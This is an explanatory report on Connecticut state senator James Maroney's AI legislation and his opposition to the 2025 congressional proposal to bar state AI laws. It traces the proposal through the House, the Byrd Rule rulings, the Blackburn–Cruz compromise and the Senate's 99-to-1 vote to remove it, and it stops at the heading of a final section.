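# James Maroney's opposition to a federal moratorium on state AI laws

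## Maroney's AI bill and his work with other states before May 2025

James Maroney is a Democratic state senator from Milford, Connecticut, who wrote his state's main bills on artificial intelligence (AI). In 2025 he argued publicly against a proposal in Congress to stop states from enforcing AI laws for ten years, and signed joint letters against it. On July 1, 2025, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the proposal, according to CT Mirror (2025), a Connecticut news site.

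When federal and state laws conflict, the federal law prevails, which lawyers call preemption. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2019) traces the doctrine to the clause of the Constitution that makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land". Congress can preempt state law expressly, by writing into a statute that states may not act, and courts can also find that a statute implies preemption. The 2025 moratorium, in the form the US House passed, was an express preemption that would have barred states and localities for ten years from enforcing laws that regulate AI.

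House Republicans put the moratorium into a budget reconciliation bill. Reconciliation is a procedure for tax and spending measures that limits US Senate debate to 20 hours, so opponents cannot block a bill by prolonging debate. Most legislation needs the votes of 60 of the 100 senators to end debate, but a reconciliation bill can pass with a simple majority, as the House Budget Committee Democrats explain.

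Maroney has sat in the Connecticut Senate, one of the two chambers of the state's General Assembly, since the 2018 election. He co-chairs the General Law Committee, a joint committee of both chambers that handles consumer protection and, as CT Mirror noted in February 2025, matters such as liquor prices and cannabis sales. He came to AI through privacy law. He helped to write Connecticut's data privacy act of 2022, which Bracy, in *US state AI legislation in 2025*, counts as the fifth comprehensive state privacy law in the country. In 2023 he won passage of a law on how state agencies use AI. He was also vice chair of the task force on AI, cybersecurity and privacy at the National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL), which serves all the state legislatures, according to Pluribus News' *Q&A* of June 2025.

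### The multistate working group

The working group that Maroney co-founded grew out of his conversations with Robert Rodriguez, a Colorado state senator who was working on a similar privacy act while Maroney drafted his. Maroney concluded that legislators get stuck in what he called their "own state silo", according to the International Association of Privacy Professionals' *What's next for US state-level AI legislation* (2023). According to Pluribus News' *AI spurs huddle of lawmakers from more than half of states*, the group first met on September 14, 2023, and more than 60 legislators from nearly 30 states took part that autumn. A year later it had over 200 members from at least 45 states. The Future of Privacy Forum (2024), a Washington think tank funded mostly by companies, organised the meetings. Maroney chaired the steering committee, which included Republicans from Alaska, Florida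 and Texas.

One purpose was to avoid what the technology industry calls a patchwork of differing state laws, which it says raises costs and slows innovation. Maroney said lawmakers had heard this complaint "loud and clear", according to Pluribus News' *Multistate AI working group swells to more than 200 lawmakers*. He wanted states to agree on shared concepts and definitions early and then adapt the rest to local needs. If Connecticut and Colorado define a "high-risk" system the same way, a company that sells hiring software in both has to classify its product only once. So Maroney had accepted much of the industry's complaint well before anyone in Congress proposed the moratorium, but he thought the states could deal with it themselves, and faster than Washington would.

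It is harder to say how well this worked. The best evidence that it did is Colorado, which in May 2024 enacted the first broad state law against discrimination by AI systems, modelled on Maroney's bill of that year. But membership carried no obligations, and the shared terms kept changing even within Connecticut. CBIA, the state's business lobby, complained in *Sweeping Artificial Intelligence Bill Stalls in House* (2024) that amendments had changed the definition of "consequential decision" several times. The multistate group also lost its organiser in February 2025, when the Future of Privacy Forum withdrew after critics of state AI laws accused it of importing European-style regulation. The forum's chief executive, Jules Polonetsky, denied this and said the group had helped to reduce the risk of conflicting state laws.

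On December 12, 2024, members of the group published an open letter, IAPP's *Why now is the time to act on US state AI legislation* (2024). Maroney signed it with the two leaders of the Connecticut Senate, Martin Looney and Bob Duff. A press release, Connecticut Senate Democrats' *Senators Looney, Duff & Maroney Sign onto Multi-State-Authored Artificial Intelligence Op-Ed* (2024), counts 62 lawmakers from 32 states, and the list of names under the letter matches both figures.

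The signatories expected Congress to do nothing, as with privacy, where they dated the last major federal law to 1998. They wanted states to pass AI laws that build on strong data privacy rules, require that people be told when AI is making a consequential decision about their lives, and keep human oversight of important decisions and critical infrastructure. They promised draft model bills by early January but said that one member's model would not commit the others. In the letter, they made no request to Congress and did not mention preemption. They noted that 31 states had enacted AI laws or resolutions in 2024, and that at least 27 had legislated on deepfakes, the realistic fake images, audio or video that AI can produce. They presented this as progress, though a critic could see it as evidence of a patchwork of state laws.

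### SB 2 in 2024

Maroney's own attempt at such a law was Senate Bill 2 (SB 2). Looney and Duff gave it the low number to mark it as a priority of the Democratic majority, and they used the same number again in 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Connecticut Lawmaker Gains Prominence as States Grapple With AI* (2024) reported that Maroney drafted the first version with help from the working group.

The 2024 bill centered on duties for "high-risk" AI systems. A system was high-risk if it made, or was a substantial factor in making, a consequential decision about a person in areas such as jobs, education, lending, housing and health care. Risk therefore depended on how someone used the software, not on its size or technical power.

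If a large property company used AI software to screen tenants, the bill would have treated the software's maker as the "developer" and the property company as the "deployer". According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Setting the Stage*, the bill would have required both to take reasonable care to avoid algorithmic discrimination. The developer would also have had to tell the deployer what the software was for, what data had gone into training it and how to limit its risks. The deployer would have had to keep a risk management policy, assess the system's impact and notify applicants before using it on them. A rejected applicant could have demanded an explanation, corrected wrong data and appealed to a human. Only the state attorney general could have enforced these duties in court.

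The Connecticut Senate passed the bill on April 24, 2024, by 24 votes to 12, with every Republican voting against it. Microsoft and IBM supported the bill, while the Consumer Technology Association, a trade group with more than 1,000 member companies, opposed it, according to Connecticut Public's *Senate Democrats pass AI bill over Lamont's objections* (2024).

Governor Ned Lamont, a Democrat and former businessman, thought the bill was premature and preferred federal rules. Matt Ritter, the Democratic speaker of the state House, decides which bills come to a vote there, and he wanted the governor's office to say outright that Lamont would veto it. Pluribus News' *Connecticut AI regulation bill crumbles amid Gov's veto threat* reported that Lamont said he would on May 7 and that the bill died that day. The session ended on May 8 without a House vote.

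Lamont said that month that if Washington would not lead, perhaps the states should, provided they acted "as a collective", according to Government Technology's *Conn. Lawmaker Leads Large-Scale Talks on AI Regulations*. On paper, this was the purpose of Maroney's working group, but the two men differed over how many states had to act before Connecticut did. In February 2025 Ritter said that Colorado alone was not enough. Dan O'Keefe, Lamont's chief innovation officer, told the General Law Committee that a state with 1% of the US population should not be among the first. Virginia's legislature had already passed a bill with similar goals by then, but its governor later vetoed it. A small state always has some reason to wait for the others, but if they all wait, they will never form the collective Lamont asked for.

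### SB 2 in 2025

The General Law Committee approved the second SB 2 by 17 votes to 4 in March 2025, according to the Connecticut General Assembly's *General Law Committee Vote Tally Sheet* (2025). The bill kept the duties on developers and deployers and extended some to "integrators", firms that build a high-risk system into their own products or services. Lamont had a rival bill, SB 1249, which MultiState's *Dueling Approaches Shape Connecticut's AI Policy* (2025) describes as more focused on innovation. It proposed an investment fund for AI and quantum technology and a regulatory "sandbox", which lets companies test products under lighter rules.

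Maroney's bill lost most of its duties on May 14, the day of the Senate vote. That morning he announced a softer version, which would have shielded companies from punitive damages if they followed a recognised framework for responsible AI. This version still didn't win the coalition he wanted, and by the evening he had removed the discrimination sections. "I'm disappointed I didn't do the work necessary to build a bigger coalition", he said the next day in Pluribus News' *Conn. Senate passes revised AI bill*, adding that he would try again in 2026.

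According to *An Act Concerning Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a section-by-section analysis by the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research, the late amendment removed the duty of reasonable care, the sections on developers and integrators, the rules for general-purpose AI models, the requirement to label synthetic content, and impact assessments. It also exempted health care providers. Colorado's law covers health care, so this part of the deal made Connecticut's bill less like the law in the one state that had already followed Maroney's model.

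The remaining provisions would mostly have required disclosure, starting in October 2026. Businesses would have had to tell consumers that they were dealing with an AI system, unless this was obvious. A deployer would have had to give notice before using a high-risk system for a consequential decision. If the decision went against the consumer, the deployer would have had to explain the main reasons in plain language, including how much the system contributed, and let the consumer correct the data. The consumer could have appealed a decision based on incorrect personal data, with human review where feasible.

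This would still have been of some use to the rejected tenant, who would have learned that software played a part in the decision and could have corrected a debt that was never hers. But she would have had no assurance that anyone had checked the software for racial bias. Gary Winfield, a Democratic senator from New Haven, voted for the bill but said it had "a glaring hole in it".

The cuts won Republican votes. Paul Cicarella, a Republican senator who had spoken against SB 2 in committee, now said it kept significant consumer protections while exposing businesses to less litigation. The bill passed 32 to 4, with all 25 Democrats and seven of the 11 Republicans in favour, according to CT Mirror (2025).

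The House held no vote on SB 2 in either year, though accounts of the 2025 bill differ. The public radio station WSHU wrote in *CT leadership opposes federal AI regulation* (2025) that the bill "failed to pass a House vote", which suggests that the House voted it down. Maroney's office wrote on June 4, in Connecticut Senate Democrats' *Even MTG Agrees* (2025), that it never reached the House floor. The official bill history, the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Artificial Intelligence* (2025), supports Maroney's office. It lists Senate passage on May 14 and ends with the bill's placement on the House calendar on May 16.

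CT Mirror and Maroney's office both blame a second veto threat from Lamont. That was probably the main reason, though Lamont had sounded warmer the day after the Senate vote, when he called Maroney's changes "constructive". Ritter also had doubts. "Are we going to regulate the moon next?" he joked at a business forum that June (Krechevsky, 2025, *At HBJ event, Lamont, Dem, GOP leaders express skepticism on AI regulation*). He worried that a company choosing where to locate would avoid the one state with AI rules.

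Parts of SB 2 became law that year through other bills. The state budget bill made it a crime to share synthetic intimate images of people without their consent and set aside $500,000 for an online AI academy. A separate privacy law gave residents the right to question certain automated decisions about them. Both chambers passed a broader AI bill, SB 5, in 2026.

The US House took up the moratorium in the same weeks. On the day of the Connecticut vote, Duff complained that congressional Republicans did not want to regulate AI but were proposing to stop the states from doing so for ten years. The US House passed the reconciliation bill, including the moratorium, the following week. According to MultiState's *Connecticut's AI Bill Sheds Major Mandates* (2025), the moratorium would apparently block enforcement even of the disclosure duties left in SB 2, while many of the bill's programmes to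 speed up the use of AI would probably survive. Connecticut's session ended on June 4 without SB 2 becoming law, and the US Senate had not yet acted on the moratorium.

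## May and June 2025: the House proposal, Maroney's arguments and the letters

Section 43201 of the reconciliation bill contained the moratorium and gave the Commerce Department $500 million for AI and newer computer systems. The first version, in the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Committee Print* (2025), applied to "any law or regulation regulating" AI. Republicans then adjusted the wording, and the House passed the bill on May 22 by 215 votes to 214. The Rules Committee had rejected an attempt by Luz Rivas, a California Democrat, to strike the moratorium, according to IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state level AI regulation heads to US Senate*.

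### The House text and its exceptions

Under the version of *H.R. 1* that the U.S. House of Representatives passed, "no State or political subdivision thereof may enforce" a law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems that have "entered into interstate commerce". The bill defines an AI model as a software component that uses AI to turn inputs into outputs, and an AI system as any data system, hardware, tool or utility that runs at least partly on AI. Its definition of an automated decision system is broader, covering any process derived from machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI that produces a score, classification or recommendation "to materially influence or replace human decision making". A landlord's tenant-screening score could meet this definition even if it came from a simple statistical formula that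 few people would call AI.

There were two exceptions. One covered laws whose main purpose and effect was to remove legal obstacles to AI or speed its adoption. Such a law could not place substantive requirements on AI, for example on design, data handling or civil liability, unless federal law imposed them or they came from a "generally applicable" law that treated comparable non-AI systems the same way. Any fee had to be reasonable and based on cost. The other, which was not in the committee's version, exempted any provision whose violation carries a criminal penalty. A committee spokesperson told IAPP that this change followed talks with consumer protection groups and would protect enforcement against child sexual abuse material.

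The scope of the first exception depended on the word "and", which joins its conditions. Read literally, the exception covered only laws that both promoted AI and passed the test of general applicability. An ordinary fraud statute does not promote AI, so it would not have qualified. Supporters of the moratorium read the text differently. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who defended the moratorium in the House, said states would remain free to apply consumer protection laws that do not target AI specifically. A court might well have agreed, because a fraud statute hardly regulates AI in the first place. Courts also tend to presume that Congress did not mean to displace state law, and the R Street Institute's *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* suggests that this presumption could have led them to read the moratorium narrowly.

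Even on the friendlier reading, "generally applicable" has no settled meaning here. Bullock (2025), in *AI Preemption and "Generally Applicable" Laws*, gives the example of Tennessee's ELVIS Act. The act bans unauthorised copying of an artist's voice by any technology, but legislators passed it because of AI. He thinks four specialists might give four different answers on whether such a law qualifies. If the broad definitions already count statistics and data analytics as automated decision systems, few tenant-screening products are also left as a non-AI comparison.

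### The May article and the case for preemption

Maroney joined the public argument on May 14, the day the Connecticut Senate passed his reduced SB 2, by publishing an open letter in the form of an article with seven other state legislators and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neural science at New York University. The day before, Privacy Daily's *Multistate AI Group Seeks GOP Buy-In Against 10-Year Moratorium* had reported that members of the multistate working group were preparing an open letter, and that Katie Fry Hester, a Democratic state senator from Maryland, was approaching Republicans who had signed the December letter. All eight legislators on the article were Democrats, so if it was the letter the group had been preparing, Hester did not recruit any Republicans in time.

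Their main complaint was that Congress would remove the states' rules and put nothing in their place. Gonzalez, Hester and colleagues (2025), in *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn't Cut States off*, pointed to Colorado's AI law and twenty states' laws on deepfakes in election campaigns, which would all become unenforceable. They thought a ban "especially dangerous" for a technology that was changing so quickly. Michelle Maldonado, a Virginia delegate and co-author, told Privacy Daily that ten years was "outsized for the speed at which technology evolves". The article also blamed lobbying by technology companies and cited a poll in which 82% of voters supported a federal agency to regulate AI, a result that fits awkwardly with an argument for state power.

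Much of the article was a reply to *1,000 AI Bills* (Frazier and Thierer, 2025), published five days earlier by Lawfare, a site on law and national security. Kevin Frazier was an AI law fellow at the University of Texas, and Adam Thierer worked at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. They counted 1,000 AI bills in roughly the first four months of 2025, the vast majority of them in the states, but accepted that many would not pass. The NCSL's count that month was about 550 state bills, so the total depends heavily on what counts as an AI bill.

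Frazier and Thierer's patchwork argument would hold even if only some of the bills passed. New York's RAISE bill would have required the largest AI developers to undergo a yearly outside audit. If a few other states enacted their own versions, Frazier and Thierer argued, a developer would need different auditors in different states, each measuring different things. They argued that large companies could manage these audits more easily than startups or open-source developers. They also quoted Jared Polis, the Democratic governor who signed Colorado's AI law, who warned that a patchwork would deter competition and asked Congress for a single federal approach.

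Frazier and Thierer also criticised Maroney's working group by name, as the coordinator of the leading bills on AI discrimination. They objected to terms such as "consequential decisions", "reasonable care" and "high-risk", which were the core of his 2024 bill. Maroney had proposed shared terms as the way to fix a patchwork of state laws. They replied, in effect, that copying a vague term into several states' laws only spreads the uncertainty, because trial courts must then work out what it means. This was the most direct challenge to Maroney's method, and the May article did not address it.

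The article answered the claim that a patchwork of state laws would make the United States lose its lead over China. Gonzalez and colleagues wrote that companies in both countries were building similar models with similar methods, so neither country would gain more than a small and brief advantage. They called the cost of regulation trivial for trillion-dollar companies and noted that China had caught up despite having more national AI regulation than the United States. But Frazier and Thierer wanted national rules for America too, so the example of China does not answer their complaint about fifty different sets of rules. The point about trillion-dollar companies also does not address the cost to startups. Gonzalez and colleagues fairly objected that Frazier and Thierer had not estimated the cost of state regulation, but they called that cost "relatively modest" without giving an estimate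 of their own.

Maroney and his co-authors had a stronger argument when they called the comparison between state laws and a coherent federal law a "false choice", because the House was offering no such law. Frazier and Thierer had described two options: a national standard that overrides state law, or a "learning period" in which governments pause new AI rules while existing law, such as consumer protection, still applies. The House chose a broader pause, which would also have blocked enforcement of AI laws that states had already passed. The precedents Frazier and Thierer cited included a 1998 moratorium on internet taxes, which Congress made permanent in 2016, and a 2004 limit on federal rules for commercial human spaceflight, which runs until 2028. Both have lasted more than ten years, so they would not reassure someone who thought a ten-year pause was too long.

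According to the law firm DLA Piper, Obernolte called the moratorium a stopgap and hoped it would not have to last the full ten years. He told a House hearing that states had become so attached to their own privacy laws that they obstructed a federal one, and he expected the same with AI. Maroney and his co-authors argued that Congress had failed to pass a privacy law after years of discussion, so the states should not wait for it to act on AI. The moratorium would have weakened the states' power to obstruct a federal AI law, but it would also have removed much of the pressure on Congress to pass one. Companies that want relief from fifty sets of rules would have had less reason to support a federal law once the state rules were suspended.

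Sean Heather of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce told the same hearing that Europe would never let its member states regulate AI by themselves. But the European Union has its own AI Act, and the House bill contained no American equivalent. Some advocates of preemption wanted to leave the states more authority than the House did. The Center for Data Innovation's *Congress Should Preempt Onslaught of State AI Laws* (2025) proposed leaving matters that are "clearly local in scope" to the states, and Frazier and Thierer suggested exceptions for policing and education.

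Connecticut's Governor Lamont, a Democrat, supported the patchwork argument. He told WSHU that it was "insane" to have fifty states "all doing their own thing", and that this would be confusing and slow down innovation. He wanted the federal government to write rules to protect children, so that Facebook would not have to comply in fifty different ways. The House provision would have ended the separate state approaches without setting the federal standard he wanted.

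Part of this dispute is about whether it is worse to have many rules or to settle too early on one. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), opponents of preemption think AI is developing so fast that experiments with policy are worth more than uniformity. That favours letting several states try different laws, but it is less helpful to a small company that has to comply with all of them at once.

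### The Tenth Amendment

Gonzalez and colleagues also thought the moratorium was "likely at odds with the 10th Amendment", which reserves to the states or the people the powers the Constitution does not give the federal government. In this simple form the objection is weak, because the Constitution gives Congress power over commerce between the states, which easily covers software that companies sell nationwide. Even Just Security's *AI Governance Needs Federalism, Not a Federally Imposed Moratorium*, which opposed the provision, accepts that Congress "clearly has the power to regulate AI". Maroney and his co-authors expected defenders to invoke interstate commerce and predicted "years of lawsuits". By the time of the House vote, Republicans had written interstate commerce into the text.

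A better version of the objection concerns how Congress uses its power. The Supreme Court's anti-commandeering doctrine bars Congress from giving orders to state governments. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the Court struck down a federal law that forbade states to authorise sports betting. The law placed no duties on private betting businesses and gave them no rights, so the Court treated it as a command to the states. Just Security finds the same fault in the moratorium, which applied only to states and came with no federal rules for private AI companies. The Airline Deregulation Act also limits what states may regulate, but it is part of a wider federal scheme and gives airlines a right to set fares and routes without state interference.

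Jared Riggs, a Yale law student, disagrees in *Moratoria After Murphy*. He thinks broad preemption without a federal standard would be bad policy but lawful. He points out that the Court in *Murphy* warned against judging a preemption clause by its phrasing, and that it has never struck one down for lack of a federal regulatory scheme. Courts already invalidate some state laws that burden interstate commerce even when Congress has not legislated on the subject, so he sees no reason Congress could not do the same by statute. He argues that a moratorium gives people and companies a right not to be subject to state AI laws. Hung (2026), however, writes in *State Autonomy in AI Governance* that the provision seemed to strain the limits of permissible preemption.

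No court had to decide the constitutional question, because the moratorium never became law. But the two sides disagree less than it first appears. Just Security accepts that Congress could comply with the Constitution by giving private actors an explicit right, and Riggs recommends writing the law in roughly that way. A successful lawsuit might therefore have led Congress to redraft the ban rather than abandon it. Maroney did not need the constitutional argument, since a lawful ban could still be unwise. In June he spoke more loosely of "states' rights" and "local control".

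### The letters from state lawmakers

The NCSL, where Maroney was vice chair of the AI task force, opposed the moratorium. In a May letter to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, it argued that "legislative flexibility is essential" because AI's effects on privacy, fraud, jobs and public safety keep changing (NCSL, 2025). Its executive committee and its president, Wayne Harper of the Utah Senate, restated their opposition on June 24, as the Senate considered its own version (NCSL, 2025).

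A larger group of lawmakers wrote under their own names on June 3. The letter had 260 signatories from all 50 states. MacKenzie counted 130 Republicans, 129 Democrats and one independent among them in *State Lawmakers Urge Congress to Drop AI Law Preemption*. Brandon Guffey, a Republican in the South Carolina House, and Liz Larson, the Democratic minority leader of the South Dakota Senate, led the letter. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI policy, published and promoted it. Maroney's office announced that he had signed, and WSHU named him as one of five signatories from Connecticut.

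The signatories argued that states are "more nimble in their response than Congress and federal agencies", as quoted in StateScoop's *State lawmakers push back on federal proposal to limit AI regulation*. They listed the kinds of laws they thought were at risk, including laws protecting patients and artists and governing how public bodies buy technology. They wrote that a ten-year freeze would stop states from working out good practice when experiments were most needed.

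The lawmakers offered to work with Congress and asked it to drop preemption from "this year's reconciliation package", according to *Bipartisan lawmakers from 50 states tell Congress*. They did not reject federal AI law. ARI's president, Brad Carson, said there was room to debate preempting some state laws if a federal framework came with it. The narrow request probably made it easier to recruit 130 Republicans. It also let the letter unite people who opposed any preemption with people who only objected to getting nothing in return. A serious federal bill might have divided them.

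### Maroney's June statements and the laws he listed

Marjorie Taylor Greene, a far-right Republican congresswoman from Georgia, voted for the reconciliation bill in May. She later wrote that she had not known about the moratorium and would have voted against the bill because of it, according to StateScoop. The bill had passed by one vote, so a vote against it from Greene would have defeated it if nobody else had switched. In a June 4 statement from Connecticut Senate Democrats, Maroney said Greene's objection should be "a wake-up call to every lawmaker".

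Maroney gave a fuller statement on June 26 in Connecticut Senate Democrats' *Maroney Responds to Trump's Push to Ban State Level AI Regulation* (2025). He appealed to New England's tradition of local control and said that states would lose the power to keep children safe online, act against "deepfake revenge porn", set rules for self-driving cars and enforce their existing data privacy laws.

Two analyses of the House text help to check this list. In *Federal Preemption of AI Regulation*, a paper for ARI, Haykel (2025) examined 16 state laws and judged that the moratorium would probably void six, might void eight and would probably spare two. MultiState sorted types of law similarly in *Congressional AI Moratorium Faces Legislative Hurdles as States Push Back*.

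Self-driving cars are Maroney's best-supported example. MultiState thought the moratorium would probably block state laws on testing and deploying them. A law requiring a human behind the wheel would have placed a requirement on an AI system, and neither exception would clearly have protected it unless it carried criminal penalties. A law that simply allowed driverless cars on the road would probably have survived, because it removes a legal obstacle. The moratorium could therefore have left a state's permission for driverless cars in force while suspending the conditions attached to it.

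He was right about some laws protecting children. Connecticut's 2023 online safety act restricts the use of minors' data for targeted advertising and profiling. Haykel put it among the eight uncertain cases because Congress did not seem to be targeting such laws, but the wording could cover them. MultiState was more pessimistic about laws that restrict algorithmic recommendations to children. Neither analysis suggests that a state would have lost all power to protect children online.

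The privacy claim was too broad, and the May article's claim that the moratorium would undo "literally every bit" of state privacy legislation was broader still. MultiState expected general privacy laws to survive, except for provisions specific to AI, such as a right to opt out of profiling for automated decisions. The rights to see or delete the data a company holds would probably have been safe. Some defenders of the moratorium also overstated their case. Neil Chilson of the libertarian Abundance Institute said that privacy laws and many other safeguards would be "completely unaffected", according to Tech Policy Press' *Why both sides are right and wrong about a moratorium*. That is hard to reconcile with the definition of an automated decision system, and Connecticut's new right to question certain automated decisions would have been an obvious target.

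The House text contradicts Maroney most clearly on deepfake pornography. Connecticut made it a crime that year to share synthetic intimate images without consent, and the exception for criminal penalties would have kept that law enforceable. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump signed in May, also requires platforms to remove such images. The greater risk was to civil remedies. Haykel concluded that the House text would spare the criminal part of Virginia's law on synthetic content but might void victims' right to sue. MultiState also thought states would probably lose the power to restrict access to software that makes sexual deepfakes.

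By June 26, however, the Senate was debating a different text. The Senate Commerce Committee's version of June 5 tied the moratorium to federal broadband money and, as Haykel noted, left out the exception for criminal penalties. Maroney did not distinguish between the two versions in his statement, but his warning about deepfake pornography fits the June 5 text much better, because a state that wanted the money might have had to stop enforcing even its criminal laws on AI.

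## June and July 2025: how the moratorium failed in the US Senate

### The Byrd Rule

The moratorium reached the Senate inside a reconciliation bill, so it needed only a simple majority if it complied with the Byrd Rule, which keeps matter "extraneous" to the budget out of such bills. The Congressional Research Service's *The Senate's Byrd Rule* (2025) lists six kinds of extraneous provision, two of which threatened the moratorium. One covers provisions that change neither federal spending or revenue nor the terms and conditions on which the government spends or collects money. The other covers provisions whose budget effects are "merely incidental" to their effects on policy.

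Any senator can object to a provision on these grounds. The presiding officer rules on the objection with advice from the Senate parliamentarian, a nonpartisan official, and a successful objection removes only that provision from the bill. Waiving the rule takes 60 votes, and Republicans held 53 seats. John Thune, the Republican majority leader, had also opposed overruling the parliamentarian to pass border and tax measures, so he was unlikely to do it for the AI moratorium.

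The House had attached its nationwide ban to $500 million for the Commerce Department's own computer systems. Supporters said the ban would stop state rules from interfering with that spending. Weil (2025), in *The House Reconciliation Bill's AI Preemption Clearly Violates the Byrd Rule*, wrote that this argument "strains credulity". It is hard to see how a state's rules on tenant screening would affect the department's software purchases. Weil pointed out that in 2021 the parliamentarian had advised against including a higher minimum wage, and legal status for some immigrants, in reconciliation bills. Both would have affected the federal budget much more directly than a ban on state AI laws.

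In a speech on June 3, Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, promised to raise the objection himself if the House language stayed in the bill. The Congressional Record's *AI Civil Rights Act* attributes the speech to Jeff Merkley of Oregon, but IAPP credits it to Markey.

### The condition on broadband money

Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, published a rewritten provision on June 5. It added $500 million for AI infrastructure to the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment programme (BEAD), which gives states $42.45 billion to extend internet access. It also made a moratorium on state AI laws a condition of funding. Eligibility criteria usually count as terms and conditions of spending, so a moratorium in this form had a much better chance of complying with the Byrd Rule.

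It was unclear which money a state would lose. MultiState read the June 5 text as denying states the whole $42 billion unless they certified that they were complying. The Commerce Department had already committed that money to the states, and Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Budget Bill Attempts to Tie BEAD Funds to AI Regulation* (2025) reported that the department could claw it back. Cruz then revised the text, renamed the moratorium a "temporary pause" and said that only the new $500 million was at stake. The parliamentarian, Elizabeth MacDonough, cleared the provision in a ruling announced on June 21, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Parliamentarian Rules in Favor of AI Moratorium* (2025).

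Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, insisted that the condition still covered all $42.45 billion of BEAD. Split evenly among the 50 states, that comes to about $850 million each, compared with $10 million each for the $500 million. A state that valued its AI laws could easily turn down $10 million but would struggle to turn down $850 million.

The doubt persisted because of the wording of Cruz's last version, printed in the Congressional Record (2025). If a state accepted any of the new money and then enforced an AI law, the department could take back "grant funds awarded to" that state. The clause did not limit this to the new funds, so a state might have risked its entire broadband grant for a small addition to it. Arnold and Bullock (2025), in *Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium*, had concluded on June 26 that a court would most likely read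 the provision as covering all $42.45 billion. They also thought private companies could probably use it in court to block state AI laws. That would make the provision hard to call a grant condition, because the companies are not parties to the grant.

MacDonough reopened her review that week and called for a rewrite, according to Axios' *Senators say parliamentarian has reopened AI pause review* (2025). On June 27 Senate Democrats announced her second ruling, which allowed the provision as long as its conditions applied only to the new $500 million. "The issue is settled", Cruz said in the Senate Commerce Committee's *ICYMI*, a press release that described the programme as "optional". If he was right about the text, Connecticut could have kept all its AI laws by declining its share of the money. The Byrd Rule had therefore taken away much of the moratorium's force but left it in the bill.

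### Republican objections and the Blackburn–Cruz compromise

Axios' *Senate parliamentarian approves revised state AI pause* (2025) pointed out that even if every Democrat voted to strike the provision, four Republicans would have to join them. The same day, the Texas Tribune (2025) named Rand Paul of Kentucky, Ron Johnson of Wisconsin, Josh Hawley of Missouri and Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee as leading Republican opponents.

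Hawley called the moratorium "really terrible policy" and told NOTUS, a Washington news site, that he had thought Republicans were "the party of individual rights". He wanted people to be able to protect their personal information and artists to be able to protect their work. Blackburn was defending Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which covers the copying of artists' voices. She also objected to the procedure, saying in Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Senators Oppose 10-Year Ban on State AI Regulation* (2025), "This is not the type of thing that we put into reconciliation bills".

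Other Republicans had narrower doubts. Kevin Cramer of North Dakota wanted to know whether the condition applied to $500 million or the whole broadband programme, a difference he called "significant" in a Politico story carried in Mostly Medicaid's *POLICY*. A senator with that worry might have accepted a better-drafted moratorium.

Cruz therefore had good reason to negotiate with Blackburn. Without her, the opponents might have had only 50 votes, and an amendment fails on a tie. On Sunday, June 29, Cruz and Blackburn announced a deal that cut the pause from ten years to five and named several kinds of law that states could keep enforcing, including laws on deceptive business practices, child online safety, child sexual abuse material and the use of a person's name, image, voice or likeness.

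To qualify for the exemption, a law still had to be "generally applicable", and it could address AI only "without undue or disproportionate burden". If a state had required every online service to check its users' ages, a chatbot company that found this expensive could have argued in court that the burden was undue. The state could not have known beforehand whether the exemption would protect its law. The Institute for Law & AI expected a great deal of litigation and thought the exemptions would probably fail to protect the laws they were meant for.

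The R Street Institute's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward* expressed less concern, arguing that the moratorium already spared generally applicable laws, including civil rights and consumer protection law, and that the deal only named a few types. But the phrase about burdens was new, and it gave companies an argument against the laws Blackburn wanted to save.

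A coalition of more than 130 organisations working on child safety, consumer protection and responsible innovation opposed the deal, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment*. Cantwell said it would give AI and social media companies "a brand-new shield against litigation and state regulation". She and Markey filed an amendment to remove the whole provision.

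Blackburn abandoned the deal on Monday night, about a day after announcing it. She explained in her office's *Blackburn Leads Effort to Remove AI Moratorium from Big Beautiful Bill* (2025) that Congress should not block the states until it had passed "federally preemptive legislation like the Kids Online Safety Act" and a privacy framework. So she accepted preemption in principle but wanted federal protections first.

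### The vote of 99 to 1

The Senate dealt with the provision after 4 a.m. on Tuesday, July 1, during an all-night series of amendment votes. Cruz formally offered the compromise and then withdrew it. He told the Senate that it would have passed easily and that President Trump had called it "a terrific agreement". He blamed "outside interests" for its collapse and said those who hated it included China, California's governor Gavin Newsom and the teachers' union leader Randi Weingarten.

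Blackburn then offered amendment 2814 for herself and Cantwell. Its full text was "Strike section 40012." Cruz had suggested adopting it by voice vote, which leaves no tally, because "many of my colleagues would prefer not to vote on this matter". Blackburn asked for a recorded vote anyway, and the Senate adopted her amendment by 99 votes to 1. Brown and O'Brien (2025) reported in *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* that the only vote to keep the moratorium came from Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican who opposed the wider budget bill.

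Far fewer senators opposed the moratorium than voted to remove it. Cruz, who had written the provision, voted for removal. So did Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican who had argued in June that "AI doesn't understand state borders" and that the country couldn't have "a patchwork of 50 states". Once the deal had collapsed, supporters had little to gain from a recorded vote for a provision that was going to lose, and several Republican governors and attorneys general would have noticed such a vote. Republican leaders also wanted to pass the budget bill before July 4 and had almost no votes to spare. That morning the Senate divided 50 to 50 on the bill, and the vice president broke the tie.

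A vote on the compromise would have been much better evidence of what senators thought. Cruz had an interest in claiming that he would have won it, but Jim Steyer, an opponent of the moratorium who runs the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, also said that "just hours earlier it looked like the moratorium might have survived". The share of senators who opposed the moratorium on principle was probably closer to half than to all.

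### Why the moratorium failed

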